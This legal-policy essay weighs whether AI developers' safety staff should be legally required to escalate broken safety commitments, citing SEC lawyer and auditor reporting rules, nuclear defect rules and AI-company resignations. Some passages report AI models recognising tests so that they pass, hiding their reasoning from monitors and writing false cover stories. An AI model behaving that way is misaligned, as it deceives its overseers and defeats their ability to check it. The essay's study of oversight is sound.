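A company can report only what its staff tell it. If an evaluator sees a note about a waived test and says nothing, the directors can't correct the problem and the company can't disclose it. A court might later treat her knowledge as the company's, but that would only determine who pays the fine. A duty that begins when the company learns of a problem also gives managers a reason not to ask, much as the ABA's actual-knowledge rule does for lawyers.

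Outside reviewers reduce this problem but don't remove it. An auditor who compares the framework with the test records may notice a missing result. She is less likely to discover that the team ran the test badly, or that a manager stopped it when early results looked poor, unless someone who was there tells her. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to interview staff for this reason, but warn that employees may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to places the assessors can't see.

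Supporters of binding the company reasonably answer that it can order its own staff to report. It can write the rule to suit each team, extend it to contractors and change it when the work changes, without exposing a junior researcher to a state penalty. But as with OpenAI's speak-up policy, the employer has little reason to discipline someone whose silence helped a launch, and a $1 million fine adds little incentive.

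Illinois's audit could supply that reason. The auditor must already assess the developer's internal controls, so a legislature could require every framework to include an escalation rule and have the auditor check whether staff follow it. She could sample waived tests, ask who knew about each waiver, and trace how far up the company staff had reported it.

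## Whether reporting duties have changed what professionals do

A legislature could impose an escalation duty on safety staff directly, or make each developer write one into its framework. Either way, the duty is worth having only if people report things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It is hard to tell whether auditors and lawyers, who already have such a duty, do this, because a successful report usually leaves no public trace. If the lawyer who found the side letter tells the chief legal officer, and the company corrects its revenue before it files, the SEC never hears about it. Public cases could therefore be rare either because lawyers obey the rule or because nobody checks whether they do.

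### A rule without cases

The SEC does not appear to have accused any lawyer of breaking Part 205's reporting rule in the 23 years since it took effect. Lorne's *Reflections on the Lawyer’s Duty of Confidence* reports no such accusation in the first 14 years, and Halper, Hogan and Magid's *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* reports none as of the summer of 2022. A first case looks unlikely soon. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC's leaders rank breaches of reporting and record-keeping rules below fraud, and they would probably not rank a lawyer's failure to report any higher.

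The closest thing to an up-the-ladder case was the SEC's 2004 settlement with John Isselmann, a company's general counsel. He had exposed wrongdoing at the company, but the SEC's staff thought he had waited too long. *SEC Brings First “Up-The-Ladder” Case* (2004) points out that the events took place in December 2002, before Part 205 existed, so the SEC accused him under older law of helping to cause the company's violation.

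The SEC was willing to pursue lawyers for other things. Its head of enforcement said in September 2004 that it had named lawyers in more than 30 actions in two years (Sudnik 2005, *Dealing with the SEC's 'Up-the-Ladder' Reporting Requirements*). But the agency has mostly disciplined lawyers who broke securities law themselves, so those who stood by while others broke it have had little to fear.

Legal privilege may be part of the reason. To prove that a lawyer should have gone to the directors, the SEC would need to know what she saw, whom she told and what they answered, but the company can usually keep its legal advice secret. Halper and colleagues doubt that the SEC could judge such advice without invading the privilege, unless the client had waived it. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said in March 2022 that the agency had not fulfilled the mandate of section 307. She suggested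 requiring lawyers to investigate warning signs and keep records supporting their advice, similar to the written record that the SEC dropped in 2003. The SEC did not take up her suggestions.

Companies have shown little interest in the optional compliance committee, which spares a lawyer from judging whether the company's answer was good enough. The SEC's *Reports of Evidence of Material Violations* (2024), a notice about the rule's paperwork, estimates that 346 of 11,484 issuers, or 3 per cent, have set one up or will do so. The estimate, which the SEC repeated in February 2025, is based on filings that mention such a committee, so it could miss companies that don't disclose theirs. More companies would probably have wanted a committee if they had expected many reports from their lawyers, but a company whose lawyers report smoothly to the chief legal officer doesn't need one either.

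In the same notice, the SEC called lawyers' internal reports "usual and customary", meaning that good lawyers would make them anyway. It said this to explain why it did not count the reports as extra paperwork, and it cited no evidence. If the SEC is right, lawyers do report wrongdoing, but not because of Part 205.

Some lawyers seem to have forgotten the rule. Kaplan, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 307/205*, recalls that many companies' law departments wrote policies and held training when the SEC first adopted it. He cites a 2010 study by Sonne in the Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics as a sign that these departments had since stopped paying it much attention. When Kaplan asked an audience at a compliance conference whether their departments regularly sent their Part 205 policy to newly hired law firms, 19 of the 20 people who answered said no. The sample is tiny, and a department that forgets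 to send out its policy may still act on evidence of fraud. Lorne wondered whether lawyers with up to ten years in practice had heard of the rules, and thought many law firms had probably stopped using their procedures.

A rule can change behaviour even when nobody enforces it, but only among people who know about it. A junior lawyer could point to Part 205 when a partner asks why she is making trouble, and a law firm may fear that a court will be less forgiving of a lawyer who ignored it. Part 205 may also have influenced the ABA, which strengthened its own rule in the month Part 205 took effect. Signs that lawyers have forgotten Part 205 are therefore stronger evidence against this kind of influence than the absence of enforcement cases.

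### What auditors have reported

Auditors' reporting is better documented, because a section 10A report goes to the SEC when a company's directors have failed to deal with a serious illegal act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has published two counts of these reports. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) found six in the first four years, to December 1999. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) found 23 more by May 2003, so the rate rose from fewer than two a year to almost seven.

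The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, which implies that the rate has stayed near five since GAO's second count. About 8,230 operating companies filed annual reports in 2023, so in a typical year roughly one company in 1,600 is the subject of a section 10A report.

The accountants' professional body told GAO that reports were rare mainly because managers or directors usually fixed the problem once the auditor raised it. The SEC similarly says the duty gives auditors extra leverage over management. On this account, the duty works mainly through the threat of a report. The explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for the profession, which had not studied the question.

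Cases against auditors who stayed silent test more directly whether auditors followed the rule. By May 2003, the SEC had received 29 reports and brought seven actions against auditors for failing to make one. Five ended in suspensions of one to ten years, one ended in fines, and one was still in court. The SEC had therefore acted on about one failure for every four reports it received, and it presumably missed other failures. Some auditors clearly broke the rule, but they took a real risk. The SEC brought its first actions in October 2000, and auditors began reporting more often in the same period, although Enron and WorldCom had also alarmed them by the end of it.

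Most of the reports they did make were useful. Of the 29 companies named, 8 had faced SEC action by May 2003 and 10 were under active investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had corrected the problem after talking to the agency.

### General Motors and the ignition switch

An internal investigation at General Motors (GM) gives a closer view of why people inside a company stay silent, which counts of reports do little to explain. GM had fitted about 2.6 million small cars, mostly from the 2003 to 2007 model years, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Investigators linked at least 13 deaths to the defect, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014, 11 years after the first missteps.

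GM's board and its chief executive, Mary Barra, hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws* says his inquiry involved more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents. His 325-page report found that GM's lawyers had failed to heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

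Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, recounts that GM lawyers who knew about the crash lawsuits asked why the company had not ordered a recall. They heard that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the problem and were doing everything they could. The lawyers were not covering anything up, but they accepted this answer and did not alert the general counsel, Michael Millikin. He told a Senate committee that he first learned of the defect in February 2014 and would have acted sooner had he known (Millikin, in *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*). GM parted with the lawyers who, in his words, "didn't do their jobs".

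An escalation duty is meant for this situation, in which someone asks the right question and settles for a poor answer. Under a rule like Part 205, the lawyers could not have settled for hearing that engineers were working on the problem, because that showed neither that nothing was wrong nor that GM had fixed it. But Part 205 itself probably did not apply to lawyers who defended crash lawsuits and had no part in GM's filings with the SEC. The ABA's model rule would have required them to escalate only if they knew that someone at GM was breaking the law, and a lawyer who believes that engineers are working on a defect may not know that. So the case is better evidence of what can happen without a clear duty than of how well a duty works.

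It also suggests a limit to what reporting duties can do. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, lists the report's criticisms of the legal staff and asks whether they were fair. One was that the lawyers had failed to raise important safety issues with more senior colleagues, which a duty might have changed. Another was that they had failed to notice a pattern across the lawsuits, and a duty to report evidence has no effect on someone who has not recognised it as evidence.

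Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM, and not everyone trusts his account. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to him that his report amounted to "a corporate defense" and left out documents showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the group is right, those managers already knew enough to act, and more reports from below might have done little except make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

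### The general counsel whom Bio-Rad fired

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, went up the ladder by sending the board's audit committee a memo alleging that the company had broken the federal law against bribing foreign officials in its business in China. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rules Alleged FCPA Violation Cannot Support SOX Claim* (2019) reports his later claim that the chief executive found out and, two days afterwards, told human resources that Wadler had "been acting a little bizarre lately" and might need to go on leave. Bio-Rad fired him in June 2013. According to Ropes & Gray's *Catnip for Whistleblowers* (2019), the company said it did so because he was bad at his job.

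Wadler sued, and in 2017 a jury found that Bio-Rad had retaliated against him and awarded him about $11 million. By then, Bio-Rad had paid $55 million to settle bribery charges, according to the law firm Buckley. The settlement does not by itself prove that Wadler was right about China.

The Ninth Circuit reduced the award in February 2019. It upheld about $8 million under California law and struck out about $2.96 million under the federal Dodd-Frank Act (Willkie's *Federal court affirms bulk of whistleblower retaliation award* (2019)). It also set aside the verdict under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) holds that the bribery law is not a "rule or regulation" of the SEC, so the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that Sarbanes-Oxley protected reports of bribery-law breaches on that ground.

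Reporting up the ladder worked in that the independent directors received the memorandum, but Wadler still lost his job and waited more than five and a half years after his dismissal for the appeal ruling. The part of the award that survived came from state law, not from the Act that had created the lawyers' duty. Although Congress put a duty and a protection in the same statute, Part 205 covers a wider range of violations than the protection does, as the court read it. This mismatch is another reason to make sure the protection is adequate before requiring anyone to report.

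Nobody can tell from Wadler's case how often such reports end badly, because a general counsel whose directors thanked him and stopped the payments would have had no reason to sue. But other lawyers are much more likely to hear about Wadler, who lost his job, and his story may discourage them even though he won most of the money.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with assets above $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and excluded those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to work out whose actions first led to its exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the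 press usually calls the whistleblower.

Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees did relatively well because they come across the facts in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for them. This supports the assumption that insiders are well placed to notice wrongdoing, which is shared by people who want to require safety staff to report and people who want only to protect those who do.

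Auditors exposed 6 per cent of the frauds before the reforms that followed Enron and WorldCom, and 24 per cent afterwards. Section 10A had already required them to report fraud for most of the earlier period, so the duty alone had not been enough. Dyck and colleagues link the rise to a new auditing standard of October 2002, which made audit teams discuss where a client's accounts might hide fraud, question managers about it and test for it. The independence rules and the new oversight board arrived at about the same time, and GAO notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also increased the penalties for failing to report fraud. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes. But auditors seem to have exposed more fraud once they had to look harder and someone was checking their work, which is a reason to pair any reporting duty for safety staff with an outside audit.

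Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. Their data stop in 2004, when that protection was new and the Department of Labor was interpreting it narrowly, so the result is stronger evidence against weak protection than against protection in general. Employees who exposed a fraud had reason to be afraid, since 82 per cent of those whose names became public alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

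Financial rewards had a clearer effect. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and a federal law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. The employees in the sample who won such cases received $46.7 million on average.

The study includes only frauds that became public, so it would leave out any fraud that a lawyer stopped by going quietly to the board, the kind of case where an escalation duty matters most.

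An experiment avoids this problem by putting different people in the same situation and changing only the legal rule. In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel ran survey experiments with a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees, comparing rewards, protection, duties to report and liability for staying silent. They found that in some cases offering a reward made people less likely to report, perhaps because payment can crowd out the feeling that reporting is the right thing to do.

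The result conflicts less with the healthcare figures than it seems to, because few people would turn down tens of millions of dollars on principle. Since a legal incentive can backfire, lawmakers considering an escalation duty should not assume that a penalty for silence can only increase reporting. However, people who answer a survey do not have to face their manager afterward. Feldman and Lobel also report a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think oneself more ethical than other people, which is a good reason to discount people's predictions that they would report misconduct.

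### When everyone must report child abuse

US states require professionals such as teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, and some states have extended the duty to every adult. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared states with and without this universal duty, using records of 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013.

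States that required everyone to report abuse had no higher rates of reports or confirmed abuse than other states. Members of the public made more of the reports there, and investigators were significantly less likely to confirm a report. This effect was almost twice as large for reports from the public as for reports from professionals. The broader duty therefore seems to have changed who reported, but not how many abused children were found. However, Ho and colleagues compared different states in a single year, not the same states before and after a change in the law, and states that chose a universal duty may have differed in other ways.

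Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) examined all kinds of child mistreatment in 2019. It found that neither universal duties nor training requirements were related to the overall likelihood that investigators would confirm a report. In states with a universal duty, investigators were less likely to confirm a report of neglect alone than one that included another kind of mistreatment. Neglect is hard to define and easy to confuse with poverty. Safety staff might have similar trouble with a duty to report anything "dangerous".

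Other evidence is more favorable to reporting duties. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* examined Canadians who had been mistreated as children. Those born after 1965, when Ontario introduced the country's first reporting duty, were more likely to have had contact with child-protection services than those born earlier. The same was true in provinces that had not yet passed such a law. Ontario's law may have influenced those provinces, but people everywhere may also have been taking child abuse more seriously. The same article cites Western Australia, where reports of child sexual abuse rose almost fourfold after the state introduced a reporting duty.

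These findings need not conflict. A new duty may prompt people who see abuse in their work to report it, while extending the duty to everyone else may add mostly weaker reports. The covered employees of an AI developer are more like teachers and doctors than the general public, because they see the evidence in their work and know how to interpret it. But a teacher who reports a parent is reporting someone with no power over her career, so even the Australian result may overstate how willing people are to report their own employer.

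Professionals also differ over when a suspicion is strong enough to report. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the United States, who have a legal duty to report, with doctors in Germany, who do not. It concluded that inconsistencies in the doctors' own thresholds influenced their reporting more than the law did. Doctors who are legally required to report a reasonable suspicion must still decide when they have one.

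## Whether such a duty could be defined and enforced for safety staff

A doctor who suspects child abuse has a legal definition of abuse to apply, but a safety researcher deciding whether a model is too dangerous has no settled standard. A law that penalised researchers for failing to report would have to define what they must report, in terms they could apply at the time and an official could check afterwards. It would also have to specify who else had the duty and give an authority the power to punish people who hold no professional licence.

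### Choosing the trigger

A lawyer under Part 205 compares what she has seen with existing law, and her duty depends on what a competent lawyer could reasonably conclude, not on what she personally believed. The SEC also ruled out judging her by hindsight, so she does not break the rule by failing to connect facts whose meaning became clear only later. Safety staff would need the same protection, because almost any odd test result can look like a warning after a disaster.

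A breach of the company's own framework comes closest to meeting this standard, because it already violates California law. According to METR, it will bring similar fines under the New York and Illinois laws. Colleagues can also recognize a breach, such as a required test that nobody ran, even if they think the model is harmless.

The match is not exact. Part 205 covers "material" violations. The SEC left "material" undefined because the word already had a settled meaning in securities law, but it has none for AI frameworks. If a company promised to put 100 questions to a model and asked only 90, one employee might see a broken commitment and another a trivial lapse. SB 53 also gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. An employee who compares the published version with what her team is doing could therefore mistake an unpublished change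 for a breach and report it. That mistake does little harm if the safety executive can show her the new text.

A more serious weakness is that a company can keep every promise and still miss a danger. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, said in September that models can increasingly detect when someone is watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). A tester who suspected that a model passed only because it recognised the test would have no breach to report if the company had run the test as promised and recorded the pass.

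SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger", which might cover her suspicion. But a duty to report such dangers would require her to guess the number of casualties. If employees were penalized for not reporting, one who could not tell whether a danger threatened 40 people or 60 would probably report it, and so would everyone else in doubt.

Legislators could add Part 205's test, so that the duty arose only when no competent colleague could reasonably deny the danger. But competent researchers disagree about so many AI risks that the duty would seldom arise, and then mainly in blatant cases, such as a model that gave a tester complete and accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. The test might be worth adding to the framework trigger for those cases alone, since a company's framework may omit the danger.

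US nuclear safety rules separate whether something departs from a written requirement from whether it is dangerous. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), a component's departure from the technical requirements in its purchase contract is a "deviation", whether or not it could hurt anyone. The firm must then determine, normally within 60 days, whether the deviation could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. If it cannot finish in time, it must send the Commission an interim report.

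A similar rule for AI would let the evaluator report a skipped test without predicting a catastrophe, and the company would then assess the danger. An AI rule should avoid a flaw in the nuclear deadline. The 60 days start when the firm completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a firm that is slow with its paperwork gets more time. The deadlines in the model duty start with the employee's report, which the company cannot postpone.

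### How many reports would be false alarms

Suppose a developer has 200 covered employees, and each decides ten times a year whether something meets the trigger. If they wrongly decide that it does in 2 per cent of those 2,000 cases, they would file 40 mistaken reports a year. Suppose also that there is one real case a year, and the employee who sees it has a 90 per cent chance of reporting it. If every report went to the board, the directors would receive about 41 a year, of which about 2 per cent would be real (0.9 divided by 40.9).

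A narrower trigger would reduce the mistakes, but it might also let an employee talk herself out of reporting the real case. The table is based on the assumption that she would not report it.

| | Broad trigger | Narrower trigger | Narrowest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that wrongly meet the trigger | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Mistaken reports a year | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that the real case is reported | 90% | 85% | 80% |
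| Total reports a year | About 41 | About 11 | About 5 |
| Share of reports that are real | 2% | 8% | 17% |

Over ten years, directors would receive about 360 fewer mistaken reports under the narrowest trigger than under the broad one, but one more real case would go unreported. Reading the extra reports might be worthwhile if that case could kill thousands of people, provided the directors recognise the real report when they get it. The broad trigger does better only if directors who read 41 reports a year recognise the real one at least eight-ninths as often as directors who read five. Directors who have found nothing in the last 40 reports may read the next one less carefully.

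These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many judgements each employee makes and how many real cases there are. A busy tester might make ten such judgements a week, not ten a year. At that rate, 200 employees would make about 100,000 judgements in a 50-week year, and a 2 per cent error rate would produce 2,000 mistaken reports. A framework trigger also helps by reducing the number of judgements, because staff have to make one only when the company has made a relevant promise. With ten judgements per employee a year as before, but ten real cases instead of one, about 18 per cent of the reports under the broad trigger would be real.

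The ladder also filters reports before they reach the board. If the safety executive could satisfy the employee in nine out of ten false alarms, only four false alarms would reach the directors each year. If he answered the real case badly, it would reach them too, and nearly a fifth of the reports they read would be real. The filter depends on employees accepting good answers. An employee who feared a penalty for stopping too soon might send everything on, so the law should clearly protect anyone who reasonably accepted an answer that later proved wrong.

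Over-reporting is already a concern in US banking. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. When FinCEN (2025) issued guidance on this duty, John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said the reports should give investigators useful information rather than "overwhelming the system with noise". The guidance covers, among other things, customers who may have arranged their transactions to avoid other reporting rules. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank has to report them only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that this was their aim. Hurley did not say how much noise there was, but the Treasury thought it bad enough to remind banks what they did not have to report.

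### When the worry is already common knowledge

Legislators could instead require an employee to report whenever she sincerely believes that a model is unsafe. Practising lawyers wanted a similar trigger for Part 205, where it would have led to fewer reports, but at today's leading AI developers it would probably lead to more reports.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills doesn't give a number for "many",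 and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, but the report leaves little doubt that the belief is widespread.

If half of the 200 employees in the example held this belief, a belief-based trigger would produce 100 reports as soon as the law took effect, most of them about the same few models. The reports would all be sincere, but directors would learn little from them that they could not read in the news. Anthropic's head of alignment research said publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and Sam Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

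Directors may not know the details. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them, or had written a false "cover story" instead. A useful report would include which model did this, in which test, and whether the company still relies on the same monitoring. Several employees also told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, so such details may not reach the board without a report.

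Under the nuclear rules, a director or officer need not notify the NRC of a defect if he actually knows that somebody has already done so in writing. An AI law could similarly excuse an employee who knows that the directors have the same evidence in writing. The exemption should cover only specific evidence, because otherwise a company could point to a newspaper article about its staff's fears and argue that nobody had anything left to report.

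A belief-based duty would also be hard to enforce fairly. To punish an employee for silence, the state would have to prove what she believed, and the best proof would be her messages to colleagues. This would put a researcher who typed "this model scares me" into the company chat at risk, but not an equally frightened colleague who wrote nothing. Staff would soon keep their fears out of writing, and the company would lose some of its most useful warnings.

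Sincere belief works better as a condition for using an internal channel, as in SB 53, than as a trigger for a duty to report, because a mistaken employee does no harm by speaking through such a channel. Directors who want to know how many of their staff are afraid would learn more from a quarterly anonymous survey than from 100 compulsory reports, and staff could answer it without risking a penalty.

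### Who would have the duty

The nuclear rules place a personal duty to notify the regulator only on directors and "responsible officers", meaning those with executive authority over the regulated activity. Others may choose to report to the NRC, which will withhold their names as far as the law allows. A similar AI law might bind ten people at a developer instead of 200, and they would be the ones with the power to delay a launch. But they may never hear of a waived test if the evaluator who finds out about it has no duty to tell them.

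The rules for junior lawyers suggest a way to bind research engineers without asking too much of them. A junior lawyer can meet her duty by telling her supervisor. The model duty leaves out this provision because a tester's manager may be running the launch, but legislators could restore it where the manager is a covered employee with the same duty. The engineer would then have to report only once, to a manager legally required to pass the report up. If her manager were outside the safety team, she would have to report to the safety executive herself.

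The law would still need to define who counts as a tester's manager. The SEC's first draft made anyone with supervisory authority over another lawyer responsible for that lawyer's reports. The ABA objected that this would cover every partner in a law firm and even senior associates, many of whom had nothing to do with the matter. The final rule covers only a lawyer who directs the junior's work on the matter. That suits AI developers, where the researcher who designs an evaluation may not be the person who conducts the tester's performance review. The researcher who directs the evaluation should have the duty to pass the report up.

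The SEC also dropped a proposal to make supervisors record why they decided not to pass on a junior's evidence. An AI law should include that requirement, because without it a manager could dismiss a report and leave no record of the report or the decision. A researcher who works directly under the safety executive should, like a deputy general counsel, have to go to the directors if the executive's answer is poor.

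Some safety staff will find evidence of a violation because the company has asked them to look into a colleague's report. Under the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2020), a lawyer whom the chief legal officer appoints to investigate has no separate duty to report what she finds, as long as she gives him the results. He must then pass them to the directors unless he and the lawyer both reasonably believe that there was no violation. A similar exemption for safety staff would prevent duplicate reports when, for example, one person notices a skipped test and five others investigate it.

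It is harder to decide whether the duty should cover contractors. The Institute for Law & AI notes that frontier developers even hire contractors as managers, but California law does not clearly protect them when they speak up, so penalising them for silence would be unfair. Until the law protects them, their contracts could require them to give a named covered employee any evidence of a broken commitment, and that employee would then have the statutory duty. A contractor who kept quiet might lose the work but would not face a state penalty.

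A lawyer on a safety team could have both the safety-staff duty and a lawyer's duty under the SEC's Part 205, or only the first. Part 205 does not cover a former litigator who designs evaluations and gives no legal advice. The ABA argued that such people should owe the organisation no more than a non-lawyer colleague does. But a lawyer can be covered without working in the legal department or having a formal agreement, because the SEC looks mainly at what she and the company understood her role to be.

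If the company's managers also ask her whether a planned launch would break the framework, she is probably acting as the company's lawyer. Part 205 would not cover her for advice on the framework alone, because it also requires some connection with the SEC, but she would have to follow her state's professional rules. An AI law should therefore let her meet both its reporting duty and her duty under the state rules with one report.

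### Punishing silence without a licence

Safety researchers have no licence to lose, but legislators have other ways to give a duty force.

A statute could penalise the employee directly, even if the regulator had never licensed them. The NRC faced a similar problem with nuclear workers who held no licence of their own. When one of them falsified records or lied to investigators, the agency could order the plant to remove the person from its licensed work, but it found that such orders "only indirectly reach an individual". Its *Deliberate misconduct* rule now lets it act against employees, contractors and consultants themselves.

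The rule is a weaker precedent for punishing silence, because it covers people who deliberately cause a violation or deliberately submit false information. An evaluator who read a note about a waived test and did nothing may only have been busy or frightened. The rule fits better when a manager destroys a report or an executive knowingly responds to one with false information, and a legislature could reasonably reserve its heaviest personal penalties for those people.

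A statute could set a modest fine for an ordinary failure to report. It could also let a court bar someone from safety work at large frontier developers, much as a lawyer or auditor can lose a licence. The ban would be easy to enforce because so few companies train these models, but it would also end most offenders' careers in the field, which seems too harsh for one unreported test. Whatever the penalty, legislators should follow Part 205 and let only a public authority enforce the duty. Otherwise the victims of a disaster could sue a junior researcher for failing to report a warning sign.

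California's Attorney General would be the obvious enforcer, since he already enforces SB 53 against companies. The Institute for Law & AI says his office needs access to specialist expertise to assess AI risks. The SEC has still not brought a case under Part 205's reporting rule, even though it has specialists in securities law, so a penalty on individual safety staff might rarely be imposed.

A company can put a reporting clause in every employment contract without any new law. But only the employer could enforce the clause, as with OpenAI's speak-up policy, and it could use the clause against an employee. If an evaluator waited three weeks, lost patience and called the Attorney General, the company could dismiss her for not having reported the matter internally at once. SB 53's rules of proof would help her. The law also forbids any contract that prevents a covered employee from making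 a protected disclosure, so a company could require her to report internally but could not make her do so before going to the state.

A professional code would have more independence, but someone would first have to create the profession. Accountants take their ethical code seriously partly because their professional bodies can expel them, and expelled members lose work. A safety researcher who broke a voluntary code could leave the body that wrote it, and developers could go on employing her. That would change only if a law or a large customer required that members of the body run certain tests or sign certain reports. In the meantime, a code could help by setting out what a competent evaluator should recognise as a broken commitment, since any statute based on Part 205's test would need such a standard.

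The last option is for the company to promise in its framework that staff will escalate concerns. SB 53 already requires a large developer to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, and the company could include the promise in that description. The Attorney General could then penalise the company for breaking the promise, as for any other broken commitment in the framework. That would give the company some reason to train its staff, record their reports and discipline people who stayed silent.

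The strength of the promise depends on its wording. If the framework says that every covered employee will report every broken commitment, the company is in breach whenever an employee stays silent, and its lawyers are unlikely to approve that wording. If it says only that the company has a policy requiring staff to report, the company can keep its promise while everyone ignores the policy. A more useful promise would be that the company will investigate every failure to report that it discovers, tell the independent directors what it found, and record what it did about the people responsible. SB 53 does not require any of these promises, and a company that made one could later withdraw it by publishing a new framework with its reasons. To prevent this, California would have to add an escalation rule to the required contents of every framework.

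## Whether safety staff could be made to resign and tell a regulator

Under the model duty, the evaluator who found the waived test has met her obligation once she tells the directors why their answer is inadequate. Even if they leave the untested model running, the duty doesn't require anyone to tell people outside the company. A legislature could also require her to resign and notify a regulator, as the SEC once proposed for outside lawyers. Whether that would achieve anything depends on how much her resignation would harm the company and what outsiders could learn from it.

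### What gives an exit its force

An auditor's resignation hurts a public company because the company needs an auditor to certify its annual accounts and must tell investors about the change. A lawyer's resignation can do similar harm if a deal cannot close without her legal opinion, or if she disowns a document that investors have relied on.

A safety researcher has no such leverage. If she resigns, her manager gives the work to a colleague and the model stays in use. AI researchers change employers often, usually for ordinary reasons, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from her departure alone.

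Legislators could create the leverage by forbidding a large developer to release a model, or use it internally, until a named safety officer signs a statement that the company ran every test its framework requires and reported the results accurately. An officer who refused to sign would hold up the launch. The statement should cover what the company did, not whether the model is safe. Illinois will require the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit, as METR notes, but developers will not have to wait for that signature before launching a model.

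If an officer refuses to sign, the company could appoint a more obliging one. The law could make that harder by requiring the new officer to read and answer her predecessor's written reasons before she signs.

Being named as an author of a model's safety report would give a researcher less leverage. The state laws don't require anyone to put their name on the report that a large developer publishes with each new model. If the report had to name the person responsible for each set of tests, a researcher could withdraw her name, as scientists do from papers they no longer trust. But readers would notice only if they knew whose name to expect, and the developer would release the model anyway.

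### What public resignations have changed

Several AI company employees have resigned publicly since 2024, all by choice.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare points out that OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Leike did not say how much the team received, so readers could not confirm that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Its board set up the Safety and Security Committee later that month, but outsiders cannot tell whether his departure influenced that decision.

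Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for human-level AI, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for human-level AI. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that OpenAI was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). Both were judging where the company was heading, which is a good reason to leave but doesn't give a regulator a particular event to investigate.

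Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on training models rather than on safety. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". His post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. But Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. A noisy-withdrawal rule based on broken commitments would therefore not have applied to the most widely read resignation of the period.

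Two of Coxon's senior colleagues at Anthropic backed much of what he said while keeping their jobs. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes calls from the heads of AI companies for slower development in the days after the post. Amodei published his plan only four days after Coxon resigned, so he may already have been working on it. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but Amodei's plan did not involve halting training, as paddo notes.

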